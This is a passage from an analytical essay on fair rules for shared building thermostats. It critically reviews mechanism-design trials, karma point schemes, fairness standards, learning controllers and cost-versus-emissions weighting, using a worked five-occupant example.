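Warming the floor to 24 °C also uses energy. *smartSDH* (Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues, 2020) suggests treating the building as an extra participant whose reported values are its running costs. If the extra heating costs $3 a day, the total for 24 °C falls from +$2 to −$1, and the room stays at 22 °C.

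Under the textbook formula, the owner would then owe $2, because the five occupants would have gained that much in total from the move. The charge gives the owner a reason to report its cost honestly. Without it, the owner could claim a cost of $3 when the true cost was $1, and keep the room at 22 °C when 24 °C was better overall. Someone would then have to check the claim against the meter.

The payments may also fail to cover the heating. If D and E each valued the move at $7, 24 °C would win even if one of them were left out, so neither would pay anything and the owner would have to cover the $3. This is a general problem. *Mechanism Design by a Politician* (2024) explains that only VCG rules always choose the option with the greatest total value and make honesty each person's best choice whatever others do, but that these rules need outside funds to balance the budget.

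### Five months of bidding on office lights

Konstantakopoulos and colleagues knew of no earlier use of VCG to control a real building. They tried it on overhead lights, which pose the same problem as a thermostat because everyone in a lighting zone shares one brightness. Twenty-seven cubicle workers at a public university in California took part for five months. Between nine and five, they could change the lights only through a web portal, which offered 33%, 67% or 100% of full brightness.

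Participants chose a favourite level, then entered how many points per hour, from 0 to 100, they would pay to have it instead of each of the other two. The software recalculated the best level whenever someone logged on, logged off or changed a figure. Points improved a participant's chances in lotteries for gift cards worth $2,900 in total. The researchers also bought everyone lunch whenever the group's combined points passed a second threshold.

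The participants became less satisfied, although in theory they should have become more satisfied. On a five-point scale, their average satisfaction with the light was 3.44 in the first seven weeks, 2.94 in the next eight and 2.96 in the last seven. Their satisfaction with the rewards fell from 3.57 to 3.16, then rose to 3.24. The lights used 35% less energy than they would have at full brightness.

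The study had no control group, so the fall in satisfaction could have come from the season, people's workloads or anything else that changed over five months. In a survey before the trial, 18 of the participants rated the lighting 4.39 out of 5 on average. That suggests a larger fall, but the question may have been worded differently.

The energy saving depends heavily on the baseline, which was full brightness. Almost any scheme that let people dim the lights would have saved some energy. By the researchers' measure, fixing the lights at 67% would have saved 33% without any points or prizes.

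The paper is also unclear about who took part. Its abstract refers to employees and its methods section to undergraduates. But half of those surveyed were aged 22 to 25, the rest were older, and most earned between $35,000 and $40,000, which fits graduate students better. This matters because the gift cards came to about $5 per person per week, which may motivate a student more than a well-paid office worker.

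### Where the money came from

smartSDH never charged anyone. It paid each participant a flat amount, minus the discomfort that the others reported:

payment to person i = n × maximum discomfort − total discomfort reported by the others

Here n is the number of participants. On the five-person floor, if nobody could report more than $4 of discomfort a day, the flat amount would be $20. The table compares the two rules when 24 °C wins and heating is free.

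| Occupant | Value of moving to 24 °C | Textbook rule | smartSDH's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | −$1 each | Pay nothing | Receive $18 each |
| D | +$1 | Pays nothing | Receives $17 |
| E | +$4 | Pays $2 | Receives $17 |

After subtracting the $1 of discomfort that A, B and C each suffer, everyone is $17 ahead. Each person still does best by answering honestly. But the payments total $88 a day, all of which has to come from outside the group, even though the total values of the two temperatures differ by only $2.

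Konstantakopoulos and colleagues chose this rule because office workers, unlike bidders at an auction, cannot walk away, and they wanted to guarantee that nobody would be worse off than without the scheme. Because the flat amount is large, people also lose little by answering carelessly. If E reported no preference, the room would stay at 22 °C and E would be $15 ahead instead of $17. The researchers suggest that a later version could let some people pay in, but somebody would have to force them to take part.

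Tushar, Tao and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Design for Controlling Set-Point Temperature of ACs in Shared Spaces*, used a rule whose only outside subsidy is the cost of maintaining a standard temperature. People who get the temperature they want compensate the others in a company e-currency, and the payments also cover any extra electricity. But the rule gives a weaker guarantee of honesty. *A Fair and Budget-Balanced Incentive Mechanism for Energy Management in Buildings* (2016) describes it as Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is best on average if the others are honest too.

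Thirty people tried the rule in a Singapore meeting room, in groups of five. Every half hour they reported how much they would value a room one degree cooler, one degree warmer or unchanged. The temperature settled at 24 °C, which saved an average of about 9% of the energy needed for a fixed 22 °C, according to a computer model. But Tushar and colleagues started at 22 °C partly because they expected most people to want a warmer room, so a simple vote would probably have saved energy too.

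### Why satisfaction fell

Konstantakopoulos and colleagues offer several explanations for their result. Some participants said they were too busy to keep reporting their preferences, and the novelty seems to have worn off. The 100-point maximum may have been too low to compensate people who disliked the light. Some participants liked the dimmer lights, while others insisted that nobody could want them so dim. The latter group apparently did not believe the software had found the best setting for everyone as a group.

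The theory may also be wrong about people. Under it, someone can dislike the light and still be content with the light and payment together, so lower satisfaction with the light would not by itself refute it. But satisfaction with the rewards also fell. The researchers had no separate measure of what participants wanted, so they could not tell how many reported honestly.

Laboratory experiments can check whether people report honestly, because the experimenter tells each person how much an outcome is worth to them. *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reviews several tests of VCG for yes-or-no decisions. When Attiyeh and colleagues explained only the rules, less than 10% of bids were truthful. Kawagoe and Mori raised the share of truthful bids from 16% to 47% by also giving people tables of what they would earn. People often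 lose nothing by reporting falsely, which makes honesty hard to learn. For example, E gets the same result by entering $3 or $300.

People can misreport without spoiling the outcome. Healy (2005), in *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design*, compared five ways of paying for a shared good. Only half the decisions under VCG were truthful, but VCG was still the most efficient of the five, and most false reports earned people as much as the truth would have. Healy also describes an experiment by Cason and colleagues in which half of the pairs reported truthfully when the choice was yes or no, and 81% did when the good could take any level in a range. People might therefore learn to report honestly more readily with a thermostat that has many settings than with a portal that has three light levels.

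The burden of reporting is a more likely cause of smartSDH's disappointing result than dishonesty. But this burden is also a problem for the theory, which assumes that people know what each setting is worth to them and can report it without effort. The values participants reported changed over time, and Konstantakopoulos and colleagues think the participants may have been learning what they preferred.

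Software could do the bidding instead. *A Mechanism Design Approach for Coordination of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which thermostats in 112 American homes bid for electricity every five minutes. Each household only had to set its preferred temperatures and move a slider between comfort and cost. But the households did not have to agree on a temperature, because each home had its own. In a shared office, the software would also need to know when people's wishes changed. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues found that sunlight, humidity and other weather readings were poor predictors of the light people wanted.

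### Wealth and health

VCG measures preferences in dollars, and a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose A earns far more than the others and reports a $4 loss for discomfort that B and C value at $1. If heating is free, the total for 24 °C falls to −$1, and the room stays at 22 °C. A pays $3 and barely notices. The payment discourages frivolous bids, but it doesn't help E, who remains in pain.

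The rule also charges people for warmth they need for their health. When 24 °C wins, E pays $2 a day for warmth that eases arthritis, or $200 over a hundred working days. A healthy colleague who likes 22 °C never has to buy that warmth. In a simulation, *Dynamic mechanism design for human-in-the-loop control of building energy consumption* (2019) replaced such charges with rewards for occupants whose participation saves energy. Rewards would be easier to accept, but in winter they would favour people who like cool rooms, and E would probably earn little.

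A defender of payments can answer part of the objection by proposing a protected minimum. Before the bidding starts, the AI would rule out any temperature that could endanger someone, so that people bid only over comfort. This would protect A's heart if a doctor could specify a safe range. It would do less for E, for whom 22 °C is painful but not dangerous. An employer could pay E's charge, as it might pay for a special chair, but E would then have to tell the employer about the arthritis.

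### Equal budgets of points

Giving everyone the same number of points, which nobody can buy or sell, would stop the rich from outbidding the poor. People would have to save their points for the days that mattered most to them. But anyone who used up their points too early would have no influence until the next allotment. Under Tushar and colleagues' policy, people with empty accounts might have no say in the choice of a room.

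"Karma" schemes avoid this by redistributing the points that people spend. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues tested one online with 400 people in groups of 20 (*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, 2024). In each of 50 rounds, the software paired people and told them privately how urgently they needed a resource. The higher bidder got it, and the group shared the points that the winners spent. About 90% of participants did better than they would have under random allocation, although many bid too much when their need was low. Food banks in the United States use a similar system to bid for donated food.

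Switching from money to points can remove VCG's guarantee that people do best by bidding honestly. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes a general method for converting money-based rules with this guarantee into points-based ones. The method requires a planner to estimate how much each person would have spent, and so to know in advance much of what the bids should reveal.

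No field trial seems to have repeated smartSDH, and the newest work on heating is still a simulation. In *Sustainable Heating with Karma*, Farjadnia, Elokda and colleagues (2026) modelled a Stockholm student flat with four units that share a limited supply of heat. They allocated the heat using points instead of money because charging money discriminates against people on low incomes. Every half hour, software bids points on each unit's behalf, and it bids more when the unit needs more heat to reach its setpoint. One unit's window was opened about twice a day. When the software divided the heat in proportion to demand, all four units became less comfortable. When it used points, the unit with the open window ran out of them and bore most of the discomfort. The researchers plan to test the scheme with real residents, and have not decided whether residents should see the bidding.

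Each of those units has its own temperature, so the scheme would need changes before five people could use it to choose one setpoint. Equal budgets also suit needs that come and go. Within each group in the online experiment, everyone had the same chance of an urgent round. E's arthritis hurts every cold day, so E would soon run out of points. Farjadnia and colleagues' scheme can return a larger share of the spent points to a unit that always needs more heat, for example because it faces north. Doing the same for E would mean deciding how many extra points E should get for having arthritis.

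## Fairness between occupants over time

Colleagues may share a thermostat for years, so small daily discomforts add up. On the five-person floor, the median rule sets 22 °C every day. Over ten days the group accumulates 80 person-degree-days of discomfort, where one person-degree-day is one person spending a day one degree from their favourite temperature. E bears 30 of these and C none.

The building could instead alternate between 22 and 23 °C. The total would rise to 85, but nobody would bear more than 25. The table shows what each person would bear under this and other ten-day plans.

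| Ten-day plan | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C every day | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Alternate 22 and 23 °C | 25 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 85 |
| 22.5 °C every day | 25 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 85 |
| Each person's favourite for two days | 24 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 104 |
| Alternate 20 and 25 °C | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 125 |

Alternating daily between 22 and 23 °C puts each person the same total number of degrees from their favourite temperature as a steady 22.5 °C, because nobody's favourite lies between 22 and 23 °C. For example, E is 3 degrees away one day and 2 the next if the temperature alternates, and 2.5 degrees away on both days if it stays steady.

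The two plans are equally good only if discomfort is proportional to distance. If it grows with the square of the distance, E's discomfort over two days is 9 + 4 = 13 units with alternating temperatures and 12.5 units at a steady 22.5 °C. The other four also each have half a unit less discomfort at the steady temperature, so everyone is better off with it.

Alternating is better if discomfort levels off a short distance from a person's favourite temperature. Suppose people are comfortable within 1 °C of their favourite and equally uncomfortable anywhere else. A steady 22.5 °C would keep only C comfortable, while alternating between 21 and 24 °C would give each of the five people five comfortable days.

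In Fanger's formula, the share of people dissatisfied rises faster and faster up to about 1.5 points from neutral, then flattens as it approaches 100%. At roughly 3.5 °C per point, the curve starts to flatten about 5 °C from a person's ideal temperature. If one person's discomfort follows a similar curve, a steady compromise suits the five occupants, while taking turns suits groups whose preferences are much further apart.

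### Five standards of fairness

Minimizing total discomfort is the simplest standard, and it selects 22 °C. People who did not know which of the five they would be could expect to bear 16 person-degree-days at 22 °C and 17 at 22.5 °C, so they would have reason to choose 22 °C. Taking the median also gives 22 °C, and it gives no one a reason to lie. But E bears the most discomfort every time, and C's perfect comfort does not compensate E. The standard also sets no limit on how badly one person may do if enough others gain a little.

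Equality requires everyone to bear the same burden. This is easy to explain, and colleagues who do the same job can reasonably ask why one of them should be colder than the rest. The last plan in the table is equal, but compared with a steady 22.5 °C, it leaves A and E no better off and B, C and D worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "levelling-down objection" for the complaint that making people more equal can harm some of them and help nobody.

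Giving priority to the worst off avoids that. The strict form of this standard makes the largest burden as small as possible, which here is 25. No plan can do better, because A's and E's distances add up to at least 5 degrees on any day. The AI can tell E that any plan that helped E more would leave A worse off than E is now. But if a hundred people liked 20 °C and one liked 25 °C, the rule would still choose 22.5 °C. Each day, the hundred would be a combined 250 person-degrees further from the temperature they like so that one person could be 2.5 degrees closer. A milder form gives extra weight to people who are worse off without ignoring everyone else, but somebody has to choose the weight.

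The Nash standard, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies people's satisfactions together and picks the setting with the largest product. Suppose each person's satisfaction is 4 points minus one for each degree from their favourite temperature. The product is 2 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 1 = 48 at 22 °C, about 49.2 at 22.5 °C, and highest near 22.3 °C, at about 50.8. The product is close to zero if any one person's satisfaction is, which protects people from very bad results. The standard also does not require comparing how strongly different people feel, because scoring E out of 40 instead of 4 would multiply every product by ten and leave the choice unchanged.

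However, the Nash result depends on what level of satisfaction counts as zero. If satisfaction starts at 10 points instead of 4, the best setting goes back to 22 °C. Somebody therefore has to decide how far from ideal a room must be before it has zero value to the person in it.

Turn-taking doesn't require measuring discomfort. Everyone can see whose turn it is, E gets two perfect days in ten, and people can swap days. But total discomfort rises to 104 person-degree-days, and E bears 26 of them, one more than at a steady 22.5 °C. Part-time workers may miss their turns. People with similar tastes also benefit from one another's turns, as D does when the room is set for E.

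### A rule borrowed from car pools

Shin, Yus and colleagues (2017) published the first study of fairness in comfort voting, *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings*. They adapted an idea from scheduling research on how members of a car pool should share the driving. Everyone in the car, including the driver, owes an equal share of each ride's driving, and over time each member should drive about as many times as their shares add up to.

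In a building, each decision about the temperature replaces a ride. Shin (2019), in *Addressing Privacy, Fairness, and Scalability Challenges for Context-Aware Applications in Smart Environments*, sets out the method in full. Everyone reports how they feel on the scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the software picks one value from that scale to stand for the whole zone. A person's loss is the distance between their vote and the chosen value. Their extra loss is their own loss minus the group's average:

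extra loss of person i = loss of person i − (total loss ÷ number of people)

The software keeps a running total for each person. Under this definition, a rule is fair if each person's total always stays within a fixed limit in either direction, however many decisions follow.

In Shin's example, five people vote −3 and one votes +3. Majority rule picks −3, so the five lose nothing and the sixth loses 6 points. The average loss is 1, so the sixth person loses 5 points more than average. If this happens every day, the sixth person's excess loss grows without limit. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median fail in the same way.

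Shin and colleagues' rule picks whichever of the seven values keeps the largest running total as small as possible. In the example it picks 0, so all six people lose 3 points each and the group's total loss rises from 6 to 18. In the simulator, a value of 0 also leaves the temperature unchanged, so the five cold people and the one hot person all get no help.

This is a standard of equality, so the levelling-down objection applies to it. With losses measured in degrees, a steady 22.5 °C on the five-person floor counts as unfair, because A and E each accumulate 0.8 degrees of extra loss every day. Alternating between 20 and 25 °C counts as perfectly fair, although it helps nobody.

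Shin proves that the running totals stay bounded, but the proof assumes that the person furthest behind gets the value they voted for. It therefore does not cover the worked example, which follows a different procedure and chooses 0, a value nobody voted for. Shin also reports that a variant minimising the largest total can fail in one contrived case.

The researchers tested the rule in two simulations. In one, ten people met weekly in the same room. Losses kept accumulating under the four ordinary rules but stayed bounded under the new rule. The new rule also caused more discomfort on average, especially when 90% of the group liked the cold, because each decision in favour of the minority made most of the room uncomfortable.

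The other simulation used five days of Wi-Fi records from a six-storey building at the University of California, Irvine, with 1,065 devices standing in for people. When half the people liked the cold and half liked the heat, the largest running total was 8.5 under majority rule, 3 under the new rule and 2.83 under the mean. The new rule did no better than the mean, which Shin attributes to most zones rarely holding more than a few people at once. Average discomfort was 0.25 points under the new rule and 0.2 under majority rule.

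The simulated people always voted honestly, but real people might not, because a rule that compensates for past losses gives them a reason to exaggerate those losses. Someone who votes −3 when they feel −1 gains a larger claim on future decisions.

### Controllers that learn to share

Other researchers have put fairness into a learning controller's reward function. In *FaiR-IoT* (Elmalaki, 2021), one group of software agents learns the setpoint each person wants. Another agent gives each person a weight and sets the thermostat to the weighted average.

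Elmalaki tested the heating controller on three simulated people in a simulated house. When the reward counted only comfort, the controller gave all the weight to the person who was at home most, because ignoring the other two produced the best average score. A person who spends more time in a building has a larger stake in its temperature, which justifies giving them more influence over it but not complete control.

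Elmalaki then made fairness half of the reward, measured by how evenly the controller had shared out the weights over time. The controller began to shift weight between the three people, and the inequality in their weights fell about thirtyfold, but comfort no longer reached its maximum.

Occupants can have equal influence under this measure without being equally comfortable. If the five occupants each had a weight of one-fifth every day, the thermostat would stay at the mean of their preferred temperatures, 22.4 °C. The measure would show perfect fairness, even though E would be 2.6 °C from their ideal temperature and C only 0.4 °C.

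*FAIRO* (Zhao, Taherisadr and Elmalaki, 2023) compares results instead. Its controller records how often the setpoint comes within 2.5 degrees of what each person wants. It finds the person whose record differs most from the others', then raises or lowers that person's weight until someone else's record differs more. The heating test was again a simulation, with three people in separate rooms sharing one thermostat for about 62 days. They wanted different temperatures for sleeping, working, relaxing and housework. The table shows how often each room's occupant was satisfied once the controller had settled.

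| Method | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRO | 64% | 65% | 64% |
| Average of the three wishes | 45% | 51% | 49% |
| Turn-taking | 75% | 79% | 70% |

FAIRO's results are the most equal, but even the least satisfied room under plain turn-taking did better than FAIRO's best room. Turn-taking is therefore better if the aim is to raise the smallest total or give priority to the worst off, and FAIRO is better only if the aim is strict equality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the lower satisfaction and attribute it to making fairness a goal.

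The scoring probably overstates how well turn-taking satisfied people. The turn passed to the next person every six minutes, and a person counted as satisfied if the setpoint was close to the temperature they wanted, whether or not the room had time to reach it. Predicted comfort, which depends on room temperature, varied more under turn-taking than under FAIRO.

In *FinA*, Zhao and Elmalaki point out that a controller could equalise discomfort by increasing it for everyone (levelling down), so one of their formulas also penalises average discomfort. Another formula picks the setting that minimises the largest total of past and present discomfort for any one person, which gives priority to whoever is worst off over time. In a 12-day simulation, this formula reduced the variation between people's accumulated discomfort to 0.004, compared with about 0.16 under either averaging or turn-taking.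 Zhao and Elmalaki describe this as improving people's perception of fairness, but they did not ask anyone how fair the settings seemed.

Fairness can also conflict with saving energy. Ma (2023), in *Diversity and Sustainability Trade-offs in Group Thermal Comfort Provision*, simulated offices in five cities under five strategies: following the majority, letting the setpoint drift towards the outdoor temperature, favouring people with past losses, a hybrid of these three, and a constant 23 °C. Like Shin and colleagues, Ma measured inequality by the spread of people's accumulated extra losses.

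Majority rule gave the best individual comfort. The fairness strategy and the hybrid did best on equality, and drifting and the hybrid did best on energy. The hybrid generally came first when Ma averaged the three scores. That average treats comfort, equality and energy as equally important, which is a moral judgement, and someone who cared mostly about comfort could reasonably choose majority rule. The poster and slides give rankings without the underlying figures, so they don't show how much less comfort the hybrid gave than majority rule.

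### Sex, age and health

If some groups regularly suffer more than others, a rule applied only to individuals may hide the pattern. The evidence is strongest for women. Sami Karjalainen's 2012 review, *Thermal comfort and gender*, found that women were more likely than men to be dissatisfied in the same conditions, by a ratio of about 1.7, especially in cool rooms. But most of the studies it covered found no significant difference in the temperature at which men and women felt neither warm nor cool.

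Clothing may explain part of the disagreement. Wang, Choi and colleagues (2017) list gender among the significant influences on how warm people feel in *Investigation of the Relationship of the Thermal Comfort Perception*. Yet according to ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, people from very different climates and cultures choose similar temperatures when their clothing, activity, humidity and air movement are alike. Even when groups have similar averages, individuals within each group can differ a great deal. Wang, de Dear and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Individual difference in thermal comfort* that individual differences affect comfort "widely and markedly".

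A well-known dispute concerns how much body heat designers assume occupants produce. In 2015 Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt measured 16 young women doing light office work and found that they produced much less heat than the standard values for that activity. They argued that those values, based on an average man, make offices too cold for women. ASHRAE replied that men and women in earlier experiments preferred the same temperature when they wore the same clothes and did the same work, and that the new study measured no men. Both findings could be correct if women also lose less heat through their skin.

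In many buildings in tropical Asia, 24 °C has become the default meaning of "comfortable", and some people assume that colder is better still, according to the Singapore Green Building Council's *Rethinking Thermal Comfort for People, Buildings and Cities*. If women are more sensitive to cold than men, they suffer most in an overcooled office. Raising the setpoint there would save energy and make the women, and many of the men, more comfortable. Men's and women's preferences conflict only once the room is no longer too cold for most people.

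When Fanger and others compared age groups in climate chambers, older and younger people in the same clothes chose much the same temperature. Designers often assume that older people want warmer rooms, because metabolism slows with age, but older people also lose less heat by evaporation, which apparently explains the result. In ordinary buildings, older people could still need more warmth, because they may move less and have more illnesses.

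Health is even harder to treat as a single category. Many people with multiple sclerosis cannot tolerate heat, while people with Raynaud's disease, which cuts off blood flow to the fingers, cannot tolerate cold. A controller that warmed the room for everyone it classed as ill would harm some of them.

### OccuReward and elderly women

In *OccuReward*, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) asked whether a language model that writes a controller's reward function would treat some groups worse than others, and whether feedback could correct this. They built four profiles from 13,440 comfort votes in an international database. The profiles leave out some groups, such as elderly men. For each profile, they took the middle half of the air temperatures at which people had reported being comfortable.

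| Profile | Votes | Comfortable range | Tolerance outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men (18–35) | 4,503 | 23.6–27.7 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Elderly women (65–95) | 298 | 21.3–23.8 °C | 1.0 °C |
| Middle-aged women (40–55) | 1,504 | 21.9–26.2 °C | 1.5 °C |
| "Health sensitive" (45–60) | 3,798 | 22.1–27.9 °C | 0.5 °C |

A profile scores 1 when the temperature is within its range. Outside the range, the score falls linearly to 0 at the limit of the tolerance. For example, 24.3 °C is half a degree above the range for elderly women, so their profile scores 0.5.

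Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote the reward function in three rounds. It received only the energy goals in the first round and feedback on energy was added in the second. The third round added the four satisfaction scores and a measure of inequality, and the model gave equity a weight of 0.15. After each round, Zaregarizi and Yavari trained a learning controller on the new reward function in a simulation of five homes. They did this five times per round, for 15 runs in all.

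Their inequality measure is 1 minus Jain's index, which Raj Jain and colleagues devised in 1984 to judge how fairly computers share resources:

inequality = 1 − (sum of scores)² ÷ (number of scores × sum of squared scores)

In the first two rounds, the scores were 0.85 for young men, 0.12 for elderly women, 0.78 for middle-aged women and 0.65 for the health-sensitive profile. They add up to 2.40 and their squares to 1.7678, so the inequality is 1 − 2.40² ÷ (4 × 1.7678), or about 0.19. In the third round, elderly women scored 0.80 and everyone else scored 1. These scores add up to 3.80 and their squares to 3.64, so the inequality is 1 − 3.80² ÷ (4 × 3.64), or about 0.008. Both results match the published figures.

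The paper describes 1 as the worst possible inequality, but with four profiles the maximum is 0.75, when one profile has everything. The index takes no account of how satisfied people are overall. If all four scores in the third round were halved, the index would still be 0.008, and if everyone scored 0.12, it would be a perfect 0. Every profile improved in this experiment, so the third round would be better by every standard that compares results, and the experiment can't help anyone choose between those standards. Zaregarizi and Yavari call this the first use of the index for thermal comfort, although Zhao and Elmalaki had already used it for heating in a simulated home.

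The result for elderly women is weak evidence about real elderly women. It rests on 298 of the 13,440 votes, about 2%, and the study took no new measurements of people. The temperature range recorded for elderly women is also the coolest of the four, although Zaregarizi and Yavari write that elderly women prefer warmer rooms and that better use of solar power and batteries offset the extra heating. That range may reflect the buildings, climates and clothes of the women surveyed more than their age. The "health sensitive" profile appears to be everyone aged 45 to 60, since the selection used age, sex and comfort but no medical information.

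It is also unclear how the controller improved comfort, since it had no direct control over the setpoints in each zone. The scores in the third round are what a steady 24.0 °C would produce, yet the paper says the homes typically ran at 25 to 26 °C, where elderly women would score 0. By the paper's own formula, an ordinary thermostat set to 23.7 °C would fully satisfy all four profiles.

Energy cost fell by 3.2% between the first round and the third, from 1.218 to 1.179 on the paper's scale. That change is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs in the third round. The third-round cost was still about 5% higher than that of a simple rule-based controller, which scored 1.125. Zaregarizi and Yavari give no satisfaction scores for that controller, so it may have been better for the occupants as well as cheaper. Their advice to check how comfort is distributed before using such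 a system is still sensible, and it applies just as much to a fixed schedule.

### When a sweater helps

Equal distance from a favourite temperature may not be an equal burden, because some people can reduce their discomfort themselves. ASHRAE's chapter lists changing clothes, activity, posture or location among the ways to do this. A thin sweater adds about 0.25 clo, which lowers the comfortable temperature by about 2 °C. If D and E each put one on, their favourite temperatures fall to 22 and 23 °C, and the total distance at 22 °C drops from 8 person-degrees to 4.

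The usual argument for keeping offices cool is that people can add clothes more easily than they can take them off. This is a good argument when a sweater is enough to keep someone warm and is little trouble to wear. But keeping offices cool always makes the same people adapt, and in summer it also uses more energy. People who are too warm sometimes have an easy remedy too. If A usually wears a suit jacket, taking it off would raise A's ideal temperature by nearly 3 °C. If the employer's dress code forbids that, the employer has caused part of A's discomfort, and it would be unfair to make E colder because of it.

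Other people cannot adapt so easily. A nurse may have to keep their forearms bare, and a sweater does little for arthritic fingers on a keyboard. A fair rule should therefore count the discomfort that remains after people have taken reasonable steps to reduce it. If D wears a sweater but E would not be helped by one, the preferred temperatures become 20, 21, 22, 22 and 25 °C. The median is still 22 °C, and E is now the only person who wants a warmer room.

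The result changes if the building also counts how much discomfort each degree causes. Suppose, as before, that each degree away from the preferred temperature causes E four times as much discomfort as anyone else. At 22 °C, E bears 12 units of discomfort a day and A bears 2. At 24 °C, they bear 4 each. No other setting gives a smaller maximum, and none gives a smaller total, even if D leaves the sweater at home. In this case, how the building measures discomfort matters more than whether it minimizes the total or gives priority to the worst off.

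Someone has to confirm that the factor of four is roughly right, but E should not have to prove it to colleagues. An occupational health adviser could assess E privately and send the controller only an adjusted weight. The adviser could do the same for A's heart condition.

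## How a controller weighs comfort against cost and emissions

A private weight for E's arthritis would enter a formula that also contains money. Many predictive and learning controllers choose the setting with the lowest total of this kind:

total = p × discomfort + energy cost + c × emissions

Here discomfort is the day's total in person-degrees, and p is the price of one person-degree. Emissions are in tonnes of carbon dioxide, and c is the price of a tonne. The energy cost is already in dollars, so its weight is 1.

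Suppose it is summer and the five-person floor is at 22 °C. Raising it to 24 °C brings D and E two degrees closer to their preferred temperatures and takes A, B and C two degrees further from theirs, which adds 2 person-degrees of discomfort overall. Suppose it also saves $6 of electricity and 15 kg of carbon dioxide that day. At $100 a tonne, the avoided emissions are worth $1.50, so the total saving is $7.50. The controller raises the temperature if p, the dollar value of one person-degree of discomfort for the day, is below $3.75.

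No sensor can measure p, so someone has to choose it. Leaving discomfort out of the formula sets p to zero. An employer might reason that an employee's day costs $320, so $3.75 is a little over 1% of it. If working one degree from the ideal temperature cuts a person's output by more than that, the employer loses money on the change. An owner who pays the electricity bill but no salaries has reason to choose a lower price.

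In this example, the carbon price matters less than how the formula counts discomfort. With c at zero, the controller moves to 24 °C if p is below $3.00, and with c at $200 a tonne, that threshold rises to $4.50. In the formula, the gains of D and E cancel most of the losses of A, B and C. If it counted only the losses, which come to 6 person-degrees, the controller would make the move only if p were below $1.25. If it counted E's discomfort four times, the move would reduce total discomfort, and the controller would make it whatever the value of p.

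This formula has much the same effect as giving the owner extra ballots under the median rule. If each degree of warmth saves the same $3.75, dividing that saving by p gives the number of ballots the owner in effect casts for the warmest setting allowed. At a p of about $1.88, the owner has two ballots and the room goes to 24 °C, just as it did when the owner openly cast two ballots at 26 °C. Nobody gains by entering a false temperature, provided the operator fixes the prices in advance. If the formula used squared distances instead, people could again gain by exaggerating, as they can under the mean.

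Designers often use weights such as 0.7 for comfort and 0.3 for cost, but the effect of these weights depends on how the designer scales each term. Suppose a designer divides discomfort by 28 person-degrees, the total discomfort at 28 °C, and divides cost by $60, the highest daily bill. One person-degree of discomfort then counts as much as $5, and the controller keeps the room at 22 °C. If the designer divides cost by $20 instead, a person-degree counts as much as $1.67 under the same weights, and the controller sets the room to 24 °C.

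The formula can include other terms, such as one for wear on the equipment. In *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that also loses points for changing the equipment's settings too often. In simulations, it used 11.2% less energy than the best rival methods, with 44.2% less discomfort and 47.3% less fluctuation in the settings. A controller that improves on every measure is better whatever the weights, so the weights matter only when improving one measure means worsening another.

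### Comfort bands

An operator can avoid putting a price on discomfort by giving the controller a comfort band, a range of permitted temperatures within which it minimises cost. On a hot day the cheapest permitted setting is usually the warmest, and on a cold day it is the coolest. The controller therefore keeps the building at one edge of the band or the other for much of the year. The table shows the results for the five occupants.

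| Band | Summer setting | Total distance (person-degrees) | Winter setting | Total distance (person-degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–23 °C | 23 °C | 9 | 21 °C | 9 |
| 20–24 °C | 24 °C | 10 | 20 °C | 12 |
| 18–26 °C | 26 °C | 18 | 18 °C | 22 |

The occupants' preferences don't affect any of these settings. If all five asked for 22 °C, a controller with the 20–24 °C band would still choose 24 °C in summer, because it applies no penalty for discomfort inside the band. It also never leaves the band, however large the saving. Whoever chose the band's width therefore decided how to trade comfort against cost before any occupant voted.

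Using the range in Standard 55 as a band has a similar effect. A controller that minimises cost will keep the building near an edge of the range, though the designer may expect it to be near the centre most of the time. Fanger's formula predicts about twice as many dissatisfied people at the edge as at the centre.

The operator could centre the band on the occupants' median and allow one degree on either side. Votes would then affect the temperature, but people would have a reason to lie. In summer the room would always be one degree warmer than the median, so C could enter 21 °C and get 22 °C. The owner's extra ballots save energy without giving people a reason to lie.

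A temperature band is still useful as an outer limit. At a p of 50 cents, the weighted formula would keep raising the temperature on the five-person floor as long as each degree saved $3.75, even well after E was too hot. A band prevents that, and applying a price within it lets the occupants' wishes affect the result.

### When cheap electricity is dirty

Using less energy usually saves money and cuts emissions. The two aims can conflict when the controller decides what time to use energy or which fuel to use. For example, a gas boiler may be cheaper to run than an electric heat pump but emit more.

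Suppose a controller can cool a building's concrete floors before dawn or in the early afternoon, using 40 kWh either way. An old tariff charges 10 cents per kWh at night and 25 cents in the daytime. Night power comes mostly from coal and emits 0.7 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, while afternoon power comes mostly from solar panels and emits 0.2 kg. Cooling at night therefore costs $4 and emits 28 kg, and cooling in the afternoon costs $10 and emits 8 kg. The controller would spend the extra $6 to avoid 20 kg of emissions only if c, the price it puts on carbon dioxide, were above $300 a tonne.

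Under a flat tariff, electricity costs the same at both times, so the controller could cut emissions without raising the bill, but it would do so only if its formula included emissions. The emissions figure should be based on the power stations that respond to a change in demand. If a gas plant supplies each extra kilowatt-hour, the building's extra demand adds emissions from gas even when most of the grid's power is nuclear.

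Some designs use the price of electricity as a stand-in for environmental benefit. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, Liang, Say and colleagues (2025) simulated a learning controller that decides when to run an air conditioner. They present it as balancing personal preferences with economic and environmental goals. Its nine kinds of input include the wholesale price of electricity and a forecast of that price, but no measure of emissions. Shifting demand away from expensive hours helps the grid when power is scarce, but it cuts emissions only if the expensive power is also dirtier.

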